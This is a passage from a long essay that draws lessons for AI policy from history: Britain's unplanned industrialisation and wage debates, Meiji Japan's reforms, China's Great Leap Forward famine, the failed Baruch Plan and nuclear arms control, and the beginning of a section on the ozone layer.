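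He acknowledges this restriction in the preface to a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he explains that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk and that other important factors bear on the best date. A reply beneath the LessWrong copy, apparently his, adds that he would not defend the focus on existing people as the correct view. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. Häggström's reading fits the 97% threshold better than the later models, which often favour waiting, although for much less time than advocates of a long ban want.

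A government that chose to wait may gain less time than expected by cutting research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how much a cut in research's share of resources delays a given level of AI capability. Suppose total resources double every year and progress is proportional to the amount spent on research. If a government halves the research share, a milestone ten years away is delayed by only about one year, because one more doubling of resources makes up for the cut.

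## Industrialisation: unplanned in Britain, planned in Japan and China

In the economists' growth models, a planner spends part of each gain in wealth on safety as soon as people want it. Industrialisation shows how long that spending can take without a planner, and how badly planners can go wrong. Britain from about 1780 to 1850 came closest to business as usual during a technological revolution. Its governments had no plan to industrialise and mostly reacted to events. Japan's rulers after 1868 and China's in 1958 did have plans.

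Britain is not a pure case of unplanned industrialisation. Juhász and Steinwender, in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, show that nineteenth-century states used a great variety of policies to promote industry, though they describe research on the effects as thin. Britain taxed imported grain to protect its farmers, and Parliament repealed old laws that had protected skilled trades, but no government combined these measures into a strategy for dealing with the new machines.

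### Engels' pause

In 1845, Friedrich Engels described how English workers stayed poor while industry boomed. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, but the average real wage (what a worker's pay would buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

Allen had output estimates for only five years between 1760 and 1860, and he interpolated the rest. For wages, he divided Charles Feinstein's figures for manual workers' earnings by an index of living costs. He then added 14% to cover salaried staff and the self-employed, who earned more. Because he used the same 14% throughout, it does not affect the trend.

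In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) finds that the first figure should be 39%, not 46%, based on the output estimates that Allen used and Crafts had helped to compile. The wage figure is more contentious because it depends on what workers bought. Suppose money wages and food prices both rise by 20%, while the price of cloth halves. A family that spends 80% of its budget on food and the rest on cloth is 13% better off, but one that spends 90% on food gains only 6%.

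Gregory Clark compiled his own price index and concluded that workers were the main winners of the industrial revolution. In *Pessimism Preserved*, an earlier working paper, Allen combined what he considered the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's indices and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. Sara Horrell later built an index that let the family budget change over time instead of pricing a fixed basket. According to LSE's *Household consumption patterns and the consumer price index, England, 1260-1869* (2024), her index resembles Allen's and Clark's until the later eighteenth century and then diverges, so the choice of basket matters most in the disputed period.

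Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf questioned the earnings figures instead. Historians usually estimate yearly incomes from daily wages without knowing how many days people worked. Their paper *Unreal wages?* used payments to workers hired by the year and found that the usual method underestimates incomes during the industrial revolution. Crafts lists the competing results.

| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780 to 1840 |
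|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen, using Feinstein's money wages and a revised price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, wages grew faster than output per worker and the gap disappears. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wage data or those of Humphries and Weisdorf, and Allen points out that even Clark's series contains a pause in wage growth. The pause probably happened, but it was milder than suggested by the two figures that writers on AI and jobs often repeat. Crafts calculates that output per worker rose by 43.9% between 1770 and 1840 and real wages by 27.1%.

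Crafts also disputes Allen's claim that profits grew at the expense of labour. A worker's standard of living depends on the price of bread and rent, but labour's share of national income depends on the price of everything the country produces. British exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper, so the two kinds of price moved apart. Crafts therefore divides money wages by the price of output and calculates

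labour's share now = labour's share then × (growth of this wage ÷ growth of output per worker)

where both growth terms are ratios of the new level to the old. From 1800 to 1840, wages measured this way rose by 34% and output per worker by 26%, which takes labour's share from 55.8% to 59.2%. Allen had it falling to 49%. Crafts finds that profits did take a larger share, but mainly from landlords. His method is the right one for dividing up national income. It is no comfort to a family whose pay bought little more bread than before.

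Britain's record also looks better when compared with what would have happened without industrialisation. Its population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate that the older economy could have supported without a fall in wages. Crafts calculates that the extra people would have reduced real wages by about 25% in the older economy, but wages rose by about 12%. The comparison relies on estimates of how wages had responded to population in earlier centuries, but it is fairer than assuming that wages would otherwise have stood still.

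Some workers lost most of their income. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, and the weekly pay of handloom weavers rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1830 they were earning 75 pence again. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) recount in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that the economist David Ricardo had expected machinery to help workers but changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles.

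Towns were also dangerous places to live. Manchester grew from 75,000 people in 1801 to 235,000 in 1841. According to figures in the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*, life expectancy at birth in large towns rose only from 32.5 years in the 1810s to 33 in the 1860s, while in the countryside it rose from about 43 to 46.5.

### Reform after the damage

The British government first responded to workers' unrest with repression. From 1811 to 1816, textile workers in the Midlands and northern England broke knitting frames, shearing frames and power looms. They called themselves Luddites, after an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected districts, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813, three of them for murdering a mill owner. Workers had few lawful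 ways to complain, since trade unions were illegal until 1824 and hardly any workers could vote.

Parliament was much slower to regulate working conditions. It passed laws on child labour in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819 but employed nobody to enforce them full time. The Factory Act of 1833 banned textile mills, except silk mills, from hiring children under nine. Children under 13 could work at most nine hours a day and 48 hours a week, and those under 18 at most 12 hours a day and never at night. According to the National Archives' *1833 Factory Act*, the younger children also had to receive two hours of schooling a day.

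The Act introduced inspection. Its text on The Victorian Web allowed the government to appoint four inspectors, who could enter any mill while it was running, day or night, and make binding rules. But there were about 4,000 mills, and UK Parliament's history of the Act describes wide evasion. Even visiting three mills every working day, each inspector would have needed more than a year to cover his share of about 1,000. Children's ages were also hard to prove because England had no general registration of births until 1837. Education in the UK's *1833 Factories Act* records that a surgeon had to certify each child's age from "Strength and Appearance".

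Still, the inspectors reported regularly to Parliament, which now had evidence that did not come from mill owners. The Act of 1844 cut the working day of children under 13 to six and a half hours, although it let them start work at age eight. It limited women to 12 hours and required owners to fence off dangerous machinery. The Act of 1847 reduced the day to ten hours for women and for young people under 18, after a year at eleven. Some owners then kept their mills running longer by employing these workers in relays, which made it almost impossible to check anyone's hours, and in 1850 a court ruled that this was legal. Parliament closed the loophole the same year by setting the times of day between which women and young people could work, but this added half an hour to their day.

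Sanitary reform was later and weaker. Cholera first reached Britain in 1831, but Parliament did not pass the Public Health Act until 1848. The Act created a central Board of Health and let towns set up local boards to manage sewers, water and street cleaning. The central board could impose a local one only where more than 23 people in every thousand died each year. Parliament abolished the central board in 1858 and did not make most of these duties compulsory until the 1860s and 1870s.

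### Why wages recovered

Allen explains both the pause and the recovery by capital accumulation. In his model, better technology is of little use without more machines, buildings and houses, because employers can hardly substitute labour for capital. If wages rose by 10% relative to the cost of capital, employers would use only about 2% more capital per worker. When invention sped up after 1800, capital therefore became scarce and profits rose. Since workers on average saved nothing, all investment had to come from capitalists and landlords. Allen estimates that

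investment = (0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share) × output

Investment is about 7% of output if profits take 20% of output and rents 22%, but about 9.5% if profits take 40% and rents 12%. Higher profits thus eventually paid for enough capital to let wages rise with productivity. When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared, because employers and builders no longer had to equip and house a growing workforce.

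Allen infers that wages could not have kept up with productivity in the early decades, since income first had to shift towards the people who saved. This is too strong, because his model leaves out government. If Parliament had taxed profits in 1810 and spent the money on sewers and houses, it would also have been accumulating capital, of the kind that the towns most lacked. The model also fits poorly with Crafts's figures, which show labour's share of income falling from 61% in 1770 to 55.8% in 1800 and then rising, whereas the model explains a fall after 1800, when invention sped up.

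Acemoglu and Johnson give more weight to the direction of technology and to bargaining. They argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks for workers or enough hiring in related industries, and that wages are unlikely to rise if workers cannot press for a share of the gains. New kinds of work did appear. Crafts reports that lower-middle-class families rose from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. This increase fits their account, but it also fits Allen's, since clerks and shopkeepers need offices and shops.

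Reform came too late to start the recovery in pay. On Allen's figures, real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, then grew by 0.86% a year until 1860 and by 1.61% a year until 1900. Most working men could not vote until the reforms of 1867 and 1884. Unions and votes may have helped after 1860, but the first rise had another cause, most likely capital and new jobs. The Factory Acts changed hours and safety, which a wage series does not measure. Cutting an eight-year-old's working day from twelve hours to six and a half may even appear in the statistics as a loss of earnings.

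### Meiji Japan

The rulers who took power in Japan in 1868, in the name of the emperor Meiji, thought the country had to industrialise to escape foreign domination. American warships had forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and treaties with the Western powers limited its import tariffs to about 5%. Japan therefore could not protect its new industries with high tariffs, as most other late industrialisers did.

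In 1871 several of Japan's most senior ministers left on a tour of the United States and Europe that lasted nearly two years. The Iwakura Mission, named after the nobleman who led it, failed to renegotiate Japan's treaties with Western powers, but its members visited factories, schools, prisons and parliaments and compared what they saw.

Japan's government ordered compulsory elementary schooling in 1872 but left parents and villages to pay most of the cost. Fewer than a third of children attended at first, and rioters burned some schools. Officials rewrote the system several times, and in 1900 the government abolished most fees. Attendance passed 90% soon afterwards.

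The land tax reform of 1873 paid for much of the programme. Farmers had previously handed over part of the harvest in rice. Under the reform, each landowner owed 3% of the land's assessed value every year, in cash. This gave the state a predictable income but left farmers with the risk of falling prices. If the price of rice halved, a farmer had to sell twice as much to pay the same tax. After farmers rose up in several prefectures in 1876, the government lowered the rate to 2.5%, but many families still lost their land when prices fell sharply in the early 1880s.

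The state also built model factories, including a silk mill at Tomioka that opened in 1872 with French machinery and instructors. Many of these businesses lost money. In 1880 the government began to sell them, often cheaply and to well-connected firms such as Mitsubishi and Mitsui. But the treasury stopped paying for the losses, and other firms had already learned the techniques.

Translation may have mattered more than the factories. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) examines whether a country could absorb the new technologies only if its people could read about them in their own language. It compares industries that stood to gain from this knowledge with others, in countries and colonies with and without access to it. Comparative advantage shifted towards the industries that could benefit, but only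 where the knowledge was available in writing.

Researchers could also compare Japan over time, because its government translated and published technical knowledge at unprecedented speed. In an earlier version of the paper, Juhász and colleagues found that productivity did not grow faster in the industries that had something to learn until the written knowledge available in Japanese matched what Germany had in 1870. Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024) describes how, in under 15 years, Japan went from exporting raw products to specialising in manufactured exports.

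Comparing industries within one country excludes causes that affect all of them equally, such as a stable government. It less reliably excludes causes that favoured the same industries as the translations did, as foreign engineers and model factories may have. The result is still plausible, because no single firm would have paid for dictionaries and manuals that its competitors could also use. Translation was also a low-risk policy, since a bad manual wastes only some paper and a few people's time.

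Other measures harmed people. In 1876 the government ended the hereditary stipends of the samurai, the old warrior class, and gave them bonds instead. The next year Saigō Takamori, who had helped to found the new regime, led former samurai from the Satsuma domain in a revolt. The new conscript army defeated them after about eight months, and well over 10,000 people died. The government printed money to pay for the war, which caused inflation. Its efforts to undo that inflation led to the fall in prices that hurt farmers in the 1880s.

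The army that put down the revolt later fought abroad, against China from 1894 and Russia from 1904. Japan took Taiwan in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. Under the constitution of 1889, the armed forces answered to the emperor and not to the cabinet, so civilian ministers had little control over them. Japan's industrialisation achieved its leaders' goal of making the country strong enough to resist the West, but Koreans had reason to judge it less favourably.

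### The Great Leap Forward

In November 1957 Mao Zedong announced that China would overtake Britain in steel production within 15 years. The Great Leap Forward began in 1958 with a steel target of 10.7 million tonnes, double the previous year's output. Villagers melted down pots and tools in backyard furnaces, and much of the metal was useless. Within months, officials merged almost all rural households into about 26,000 communes, which controlled the land, the work and often the kitchens.

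Party leaders praised officials who reported enormous harvests and suspected those who did not of lacking commitment. Reported harvests therefore rose much faster than actual harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958 and eventually reduced the figure to about 200 million. In the meantime it had moved labour from the fields to the furnaces and planned its grain purchases as if food were plentiful.

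The famine that followed killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in the countryside, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). The range is wide partly because many deaths went unrecorded and partly because demographers have to estimate how many people would have died anyway. With a rural population of roughly 550 million, changing the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand shifts the three-year total by more than 1.5 million.

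A bad harvest alone does not explain the famine. In a 2010 draft, Meng and colleagues estimated that food production in 1959 was 13% lower than the year before, but still almost three times what was needed to prevent famine deaths. They also found that rural regions that produced more food per person had higher mortality during the famine, the opposite of the pattern in normal years.

Their explanation is the procurement system, through which the state took grain from the villages. The government based each region's quota on expected production, took a larger share from more productive regions, and could not adjust the quotas to the actual harvest. An invented example shows how this could kill people in the most productive regions. Suppose each person needs 175 kg of grain a year to survive, and the state plans to leave each person 220 kg.

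| Grain per person | Fertile region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 kg | 250 kg |
| Fixed quota | 180 kg | 30 kg |
| Actual harvest, 13% lower | 348 kg | 217.5 kg |
| Left after the fixed quota | 168 kg | 187.5 kg |
| Left if the quota falls with the harvest | 191 kg | 191 kg |

If the two regions have equal populations, an average of almost 178 kg per person is left. That is enough to live on, yet people in the fertile region starve. If the quota were a percentage of the actual harvest, everyone would survive and the state would collect 13% less.

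Meng and colleagues conclude that this combination of inflexibility and progressive quotas was necessary to produce the pattern of deaths. Even honest officials who expected a normal year would have set quotas too high, and false reports made the excess larger.

The government had a chance to correct the Leap in July 1959, when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised it in a private letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and began a campaign against "rightists", after which officials who knew that people were starving had good reason to keep quiet. The government did not retreat on a large scale until the winter of 1960 to 1961. It then imported grain, lowered quotas and gave families back their private plots.

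### How governments found their mistakes

Japan's mistake over the land tax and China's over grain quotas differed in how fast they did harm. A tax that is too high ruins families over several years, during which they can borrow, sell land or move away. An excessive grain quota can kill them in one winter, particularly when the commune controls all the food. Neither democracy nor a quicker response explains why Japan fared better. It had no elected national parliament until 1890, and its government learned from riots that the land tax was too high. It took about four years to lower the tax, while China's leaders took about three to abandon the Leap. Mistakes that do harm quickly need even faster correction, which a quota tied to the real harvest would have provided without waiting for anyone in Beijing to change his mind.

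Who supplied the information also mattered. Britain's factory inspectors did not work for the mill owners, and Japan's treasury recorded the state factories' losses in its own accounts. In China, the central government learned the size of the harvest from officials whose careers depended on the figures they reported. Independent inspectors would have helped only if the leadership had been willing to listen to them, which Peng's dismissal makes doubtful. Japan's ministers could sell a failing silk mill without admitting that the whole programme was a mistake, but Mao had tied his authority to the Leap, so reports of hunger were also criticisms of him.

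The scale of the change made this worse, because the communes covered nearly the whole countryside within months and left planners no large region under the old system for comparison. A trial in one province, the kind of piecemeal reform the philosopher Karl Popper recommended, might have revealed the problem while the rest of the country could still send food.

A government can be good at correcting one kind of mistake and bad at correcting another. Britain regulated children's working hours decades before it provided most towns with decent drains. The Japanese state reformed its schools, taxes and factories within a generation, but it had no comparable way to restrain its army, and the military victories of 1895 and 1905 gave nobody in power a reason to create one.

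Japan also had an easier task because it was copying countries that had already industrialised. The members of the Iwakura Mission could ride on a working railway and ask what it had cost. They did not have to guess whether railways were possible or how they would change a country, so they escaped much of the ignorance that David Collingridge thought made new technologies hard to control. Having a model was not enough by itself. China's planners had British steel output and Soviet industry to imitate, but they relied on backyard furnaces and nationwide communes, which were untested methods. A civilisation with the most advanced technology in existence has no model to copy, just as Britain had none in 1780.

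## Nuclear weapons: the Baruch Plan and what came instead

When the United States built the atomic bomb in 1945, it had no other country's experience to learn from. Its officials expected rivals to build their own within years, though they disagreed about how many. They could go on making bombs and respond when a rival caught up, or they could try to bring the technology under international control first. In 1946 they officially proposed international control, but the proposal had failed by early 1947.

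### Why inspection was not enough

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. The committee gave the job to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the consultants first considered and unanimously rejected the obvious idea of a treaty banning atomic weapons and enforced by inspectors.

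Their main reason was that peaceful and military uses of atomic energy need mostly the same plants and materials. A country could do much of the work on a bomb openly and legally, so inspectors would have to guess its intentions. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because they could not search for a factory that used a principle unknown to them, but good scientists would not want a career in policing. A single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. And any government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

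The consultants therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the dangerous activities. Its first task, according to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, would be to take control of the world's uranium and thorium. It would also run the plants that made bomb material and do its own research, which would attract able scientists. Inspectors would not have to work out what a uranium mine was for, because any mine run by anyone but the authority would already be a violation.

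The plan relied on uranium as a bottleneck, since nobody could start a chain reaction without it. Bostrom's imaginary bomb, made of glass, metal and a battery, would have had no such bottleneck. People who now propose inspecting AI chips hope that chipmaking provides one for AI.

The plan itself had weaknesses. The consultants thought the authority could supply countries with "denatured" fuel that was useless for bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is technically impossible. The consultants also wanted to spread the authority's plants among many countries, so that no single country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed, but this would have given many governments plants to seize.

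### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. In his speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the authority but demanded fixed penalties that no country could veto. Under the ordinary rules, the Soviet Union could have vetoed any penalty against it, because it was one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

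Baruch also proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control and punishment was working. The consultants had likewise allowed American production to continue until an unspecified later stage. But Baruch's plan called for an early survey of uranium and thorium, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have taken the information and then abandoned the plan with little loss to itself.

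The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a draft treaty that banned atomic weapons first.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them, with more mining and refining left to private firms | States keep them but may not make weapons |
| Punishment | Left open | Fixed penalties, no veto | Each state's own laws, with the veto kept |
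| American bombs | Given up at a later stage | Given up once control works | Destroyed within three months |

The Soviet position shifted a little that autumn. The historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that a scientific adviser warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose all verification, meaning checks on whether each side was keeping the agreement. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Gromyko even accepted that inspectors could take day-to-day decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over punishment.

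Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of 1946. On 30 December the commission adopted his principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) called the vote a triumph for the American plan in his newspaper report from that day, reprinted as *1946*. But the commission's report had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Debate continued into 1948, although the plan was dead by early 1947 according to OSTI's *International Control*, the US Energy Department's history. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

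### Why the talks failed

The most heated dispute was over the veto, which was probably the least important issue. The only serious sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, and a Security Council veto could not stop the other signatories from fighting. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made much the same point at the time.

Whether disarmament or international control should come first was a real obstacle. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, nobody could be sure that the Soviet Union was not secretly building some. If control came first, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory while its rival was still armed. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both at once. Smaller steps would have helped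 only partly, because a country can give up its bombs in stages but cannot make a secret plant secret again once foreigners know where it is.

That was especially dangerous for a government as secretive as Stalin's. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have given American bombers a list of targets. Soviet fear of an attack had some basis, since several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured striking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied both sides.

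It is also doubtful that either government wanted an agreement on terms the other could accept. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. On 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb on a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll.

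Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would probably not have prevented it. They think clearer policymaking would have made little difference. The historian Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe suggest he was motivated by vanity, caution and a wish to protect private industry. If Maddock is right, 1946 was not a fair test of international control, because nobody made a sincere offer.

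Another historian, Vladislav Zubok, has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Stalin was 66, so his death was not a very distant possibility, although Zaidi and Dafoe list it among their "distant" counterfactuals. But his successors would have faced the same problem over the order of steps. The evidence that Stalin would have refused is stronger than the evidence that Baruch was insincere, so a more generous American offer would probably have failed too.

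In the simple test for strategies, *q* is the chance that a plan takes hold, and for the Baruch Plan it was close to zero. The known downside of trying was modest. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the negotiations might cut as much as a year from the five a well-equipped country would need to build a bomb. An agreement that took hold and later collapsed could have been much worse. Baruch warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

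### The arms race

The number of warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. It peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Both countries had also hidden missiles in submarines and built hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful than the bombs of 1945.

Several incidents could have started a war by mistake. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one member of the crew, the captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers display a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered reflected sunlight as missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported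 the warning as a false alarm, although he could not be sure.

It is hard to tell how close these incidents came to war. Petrov controlled no missiles, and his superiors would have had to believe a warning and persuade the country's leaders to act on it within minutes. Accounts of the submarine incident also conflict. But the people involved were relying on equipment that had just failed, and they had very little time.

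### Steering in pieces

After the Cuban crisis, governments began to agree on narrower measures. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty banned the tests that other countries could detect from abroad, which avoided the dispute over secrecy that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests.

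The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, addressed the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), known as safeguards. In return they may use nuclear power. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

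Safeguards resemble the system that Barnard and colleagues rejected, since countries own their plants and outsiders check them. Inspectors compare records and measurements to calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, an honest operator could appear to have lost 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a first bomb, so a thief could take enough for several bombs without the loss exceeding the measurement error. Cameras and seals reduce this problem, and few countries have plants of that size. Undeclared sites are even harder to monitor. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large Iraqi weapons programme that their routine visits to declared sites had missed. The IAEA then asked states for wider access, and many agreed.

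In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared that by the 1970s there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states. There were four then and there are nine now. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Kennedy was describing a possibility to avoid, so the low number does not mean that he misjudged how far nuclear weapons would have spread without efforts to stop them.

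The treaty was not the only reason countries went without a bomb. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. Others decided that a bomb would do them more harm than good. Inspection was more useful than the consultants of 1946 expected, probably because most of the inspected countries had other reasons to do without a bomb and wanted proof that their neighbours were doing the same. Inspection did not stop North Korea, whose government was willing to leave the treaty.

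The two superpowers found limits on their own arsenals easier to accept once satellites let each count the other's missile silos without sending anyone across the border. They signed their first such agreements in 1972. They did not agree to regular inspections on each other's territory until a 1987 treaty, signed when the reformer Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. Deep cuts followed as the Cold War ended, only partly because of treaties. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, with no treaty or inspections.

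### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other's forces up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), but the pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and they never resumed.

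Nothing equivalent has replaced it. Two days after the expiry, the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. An article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Садитесь, тройка!*, instead describes a complete absence of treaties, tacit understandings and talks on limiting arsenals. Some older agreements on preventing accidental war remain in force. Vladimir Putin offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, but the United States did not take up the offer and wants any new agreement to include China. China thinks it is too early to join because its arsenal is much smaller.

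In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. Such a declaration does not limit how many warheads any country can have.

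SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates the warheads in military stockpiles, meaning those available for use, as follows.

| Country | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| China | 600 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
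| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 |

The world's usable stockpile of nuclear warheads grew by 131, but the total inventory fell slightly, from 12,241 to 12,187, because the number of retired warheads fell by 185. France also plans to enlarge its arsenal and will stop publishing its size, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*.

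### Good management or luck

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. An optimist can argue that muddling through worked, because deterrence made leaders cautious and after each scare they added a safeguard, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. A pessimist can reply that a dangerous policy sometimes ends well, so the absence of nuclear war doesn't show that this one was safe.

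The 77 years without nuclear war since the Soviet test in 1949 give only a rough idea of how likely such a war is. If the yearly chance, *p*, has been constant, the chance of getting through all 77 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 77 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |
| 1% | 46% | 54% |
| 2% | 21% | 79% |
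| 5% | 2% | 98% |

The record makes a yearly risk of 5% hard to believe. But that record is only twice as likely under a yearly risk of 0.1% as under one of 1%, and those two risks imply very different futures.

A selection effect may weaken the evidence further, because people can only look back on a history that someone survived. If 1,000 worlds each had a 5% yearly risk of a war that kills everyone, about 19 would survive for 77 years, and the historians in all 19 would find no such war in their past. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, about 926 would survive, and their historians would find the same. A historian who knows only that her world has survived cannot tell which of the two risks it faced. Ćirković and two colleagues named this effect the "anthropic shadow".

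A real nuclear war would probably have left survivors, so the effect is only partial. Let *S* be the chance of 77 peaceful years and *f* the fraction of people who would still be around to study the past if there had been a war. The chance that a randomly chosen person looks back on peace is then

*S* ÷ (*S* + (1 − *S*) × *f*)

If nobody survives a war, *f* is 0 and the chance that a survivor sees a peaceful record is 100% whatever the yearly risk of war, so the record is no evidence about that risk. If *f* is one half, the chance is 96% for a yearly risk of 0.1% and 63% for a risk of 1%, so the record favours the lower risk by about 1.5 to 1, instead of 2 to 1.

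Philosophers disagree about this correction. Some hold that a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which more people exist. On that view, our existence makes the safer worlds more likely, because more of them still have historians, and this cancels the correction. Even then, 77 years is too short a record to show that the risk is low.

False alarms are more informative in one respect, since they leave witnesses, but someone still has to estimate how likely each was to end in war. If there were five serious incidents, the chance that at least one would have led to war was about 10% if each had a 2% chance of escalating, and 67% if each had a 20% chance. Historians can narrow that range by finding out who had authority to launch and what they believed at the time. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend a similar approach to the Baruch Plan, because it is a single case that one large shock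 could have changed. They put more weight on how people made their decisions than on the outcome.

The case for muddling through is stronger for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons than for avoiding nuclear war. Dozens of governments could have built a bomb and did not, and researchers can compare their decisions. The avoidance of nuclear war is a single case. Researchers cannot tell from it whether the Baruch Plan would have been safer, since the plan carried its own risk of a sudden race to seize the international authority's plants.

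## The ozone layer: the Montreal Protocol

The Baruch Plan failed largely because neither superpower could disarm or open its territory without exposing itself to the other. Governments had an easier problem in the 1980s with the industrial gases that were destroying the ozone layer, because no government became safer by releasing more of them. In 1987 negotiators agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since joined. Scientists have tried to calculate what would have happened without it.

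Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

### From hypothesis to hole

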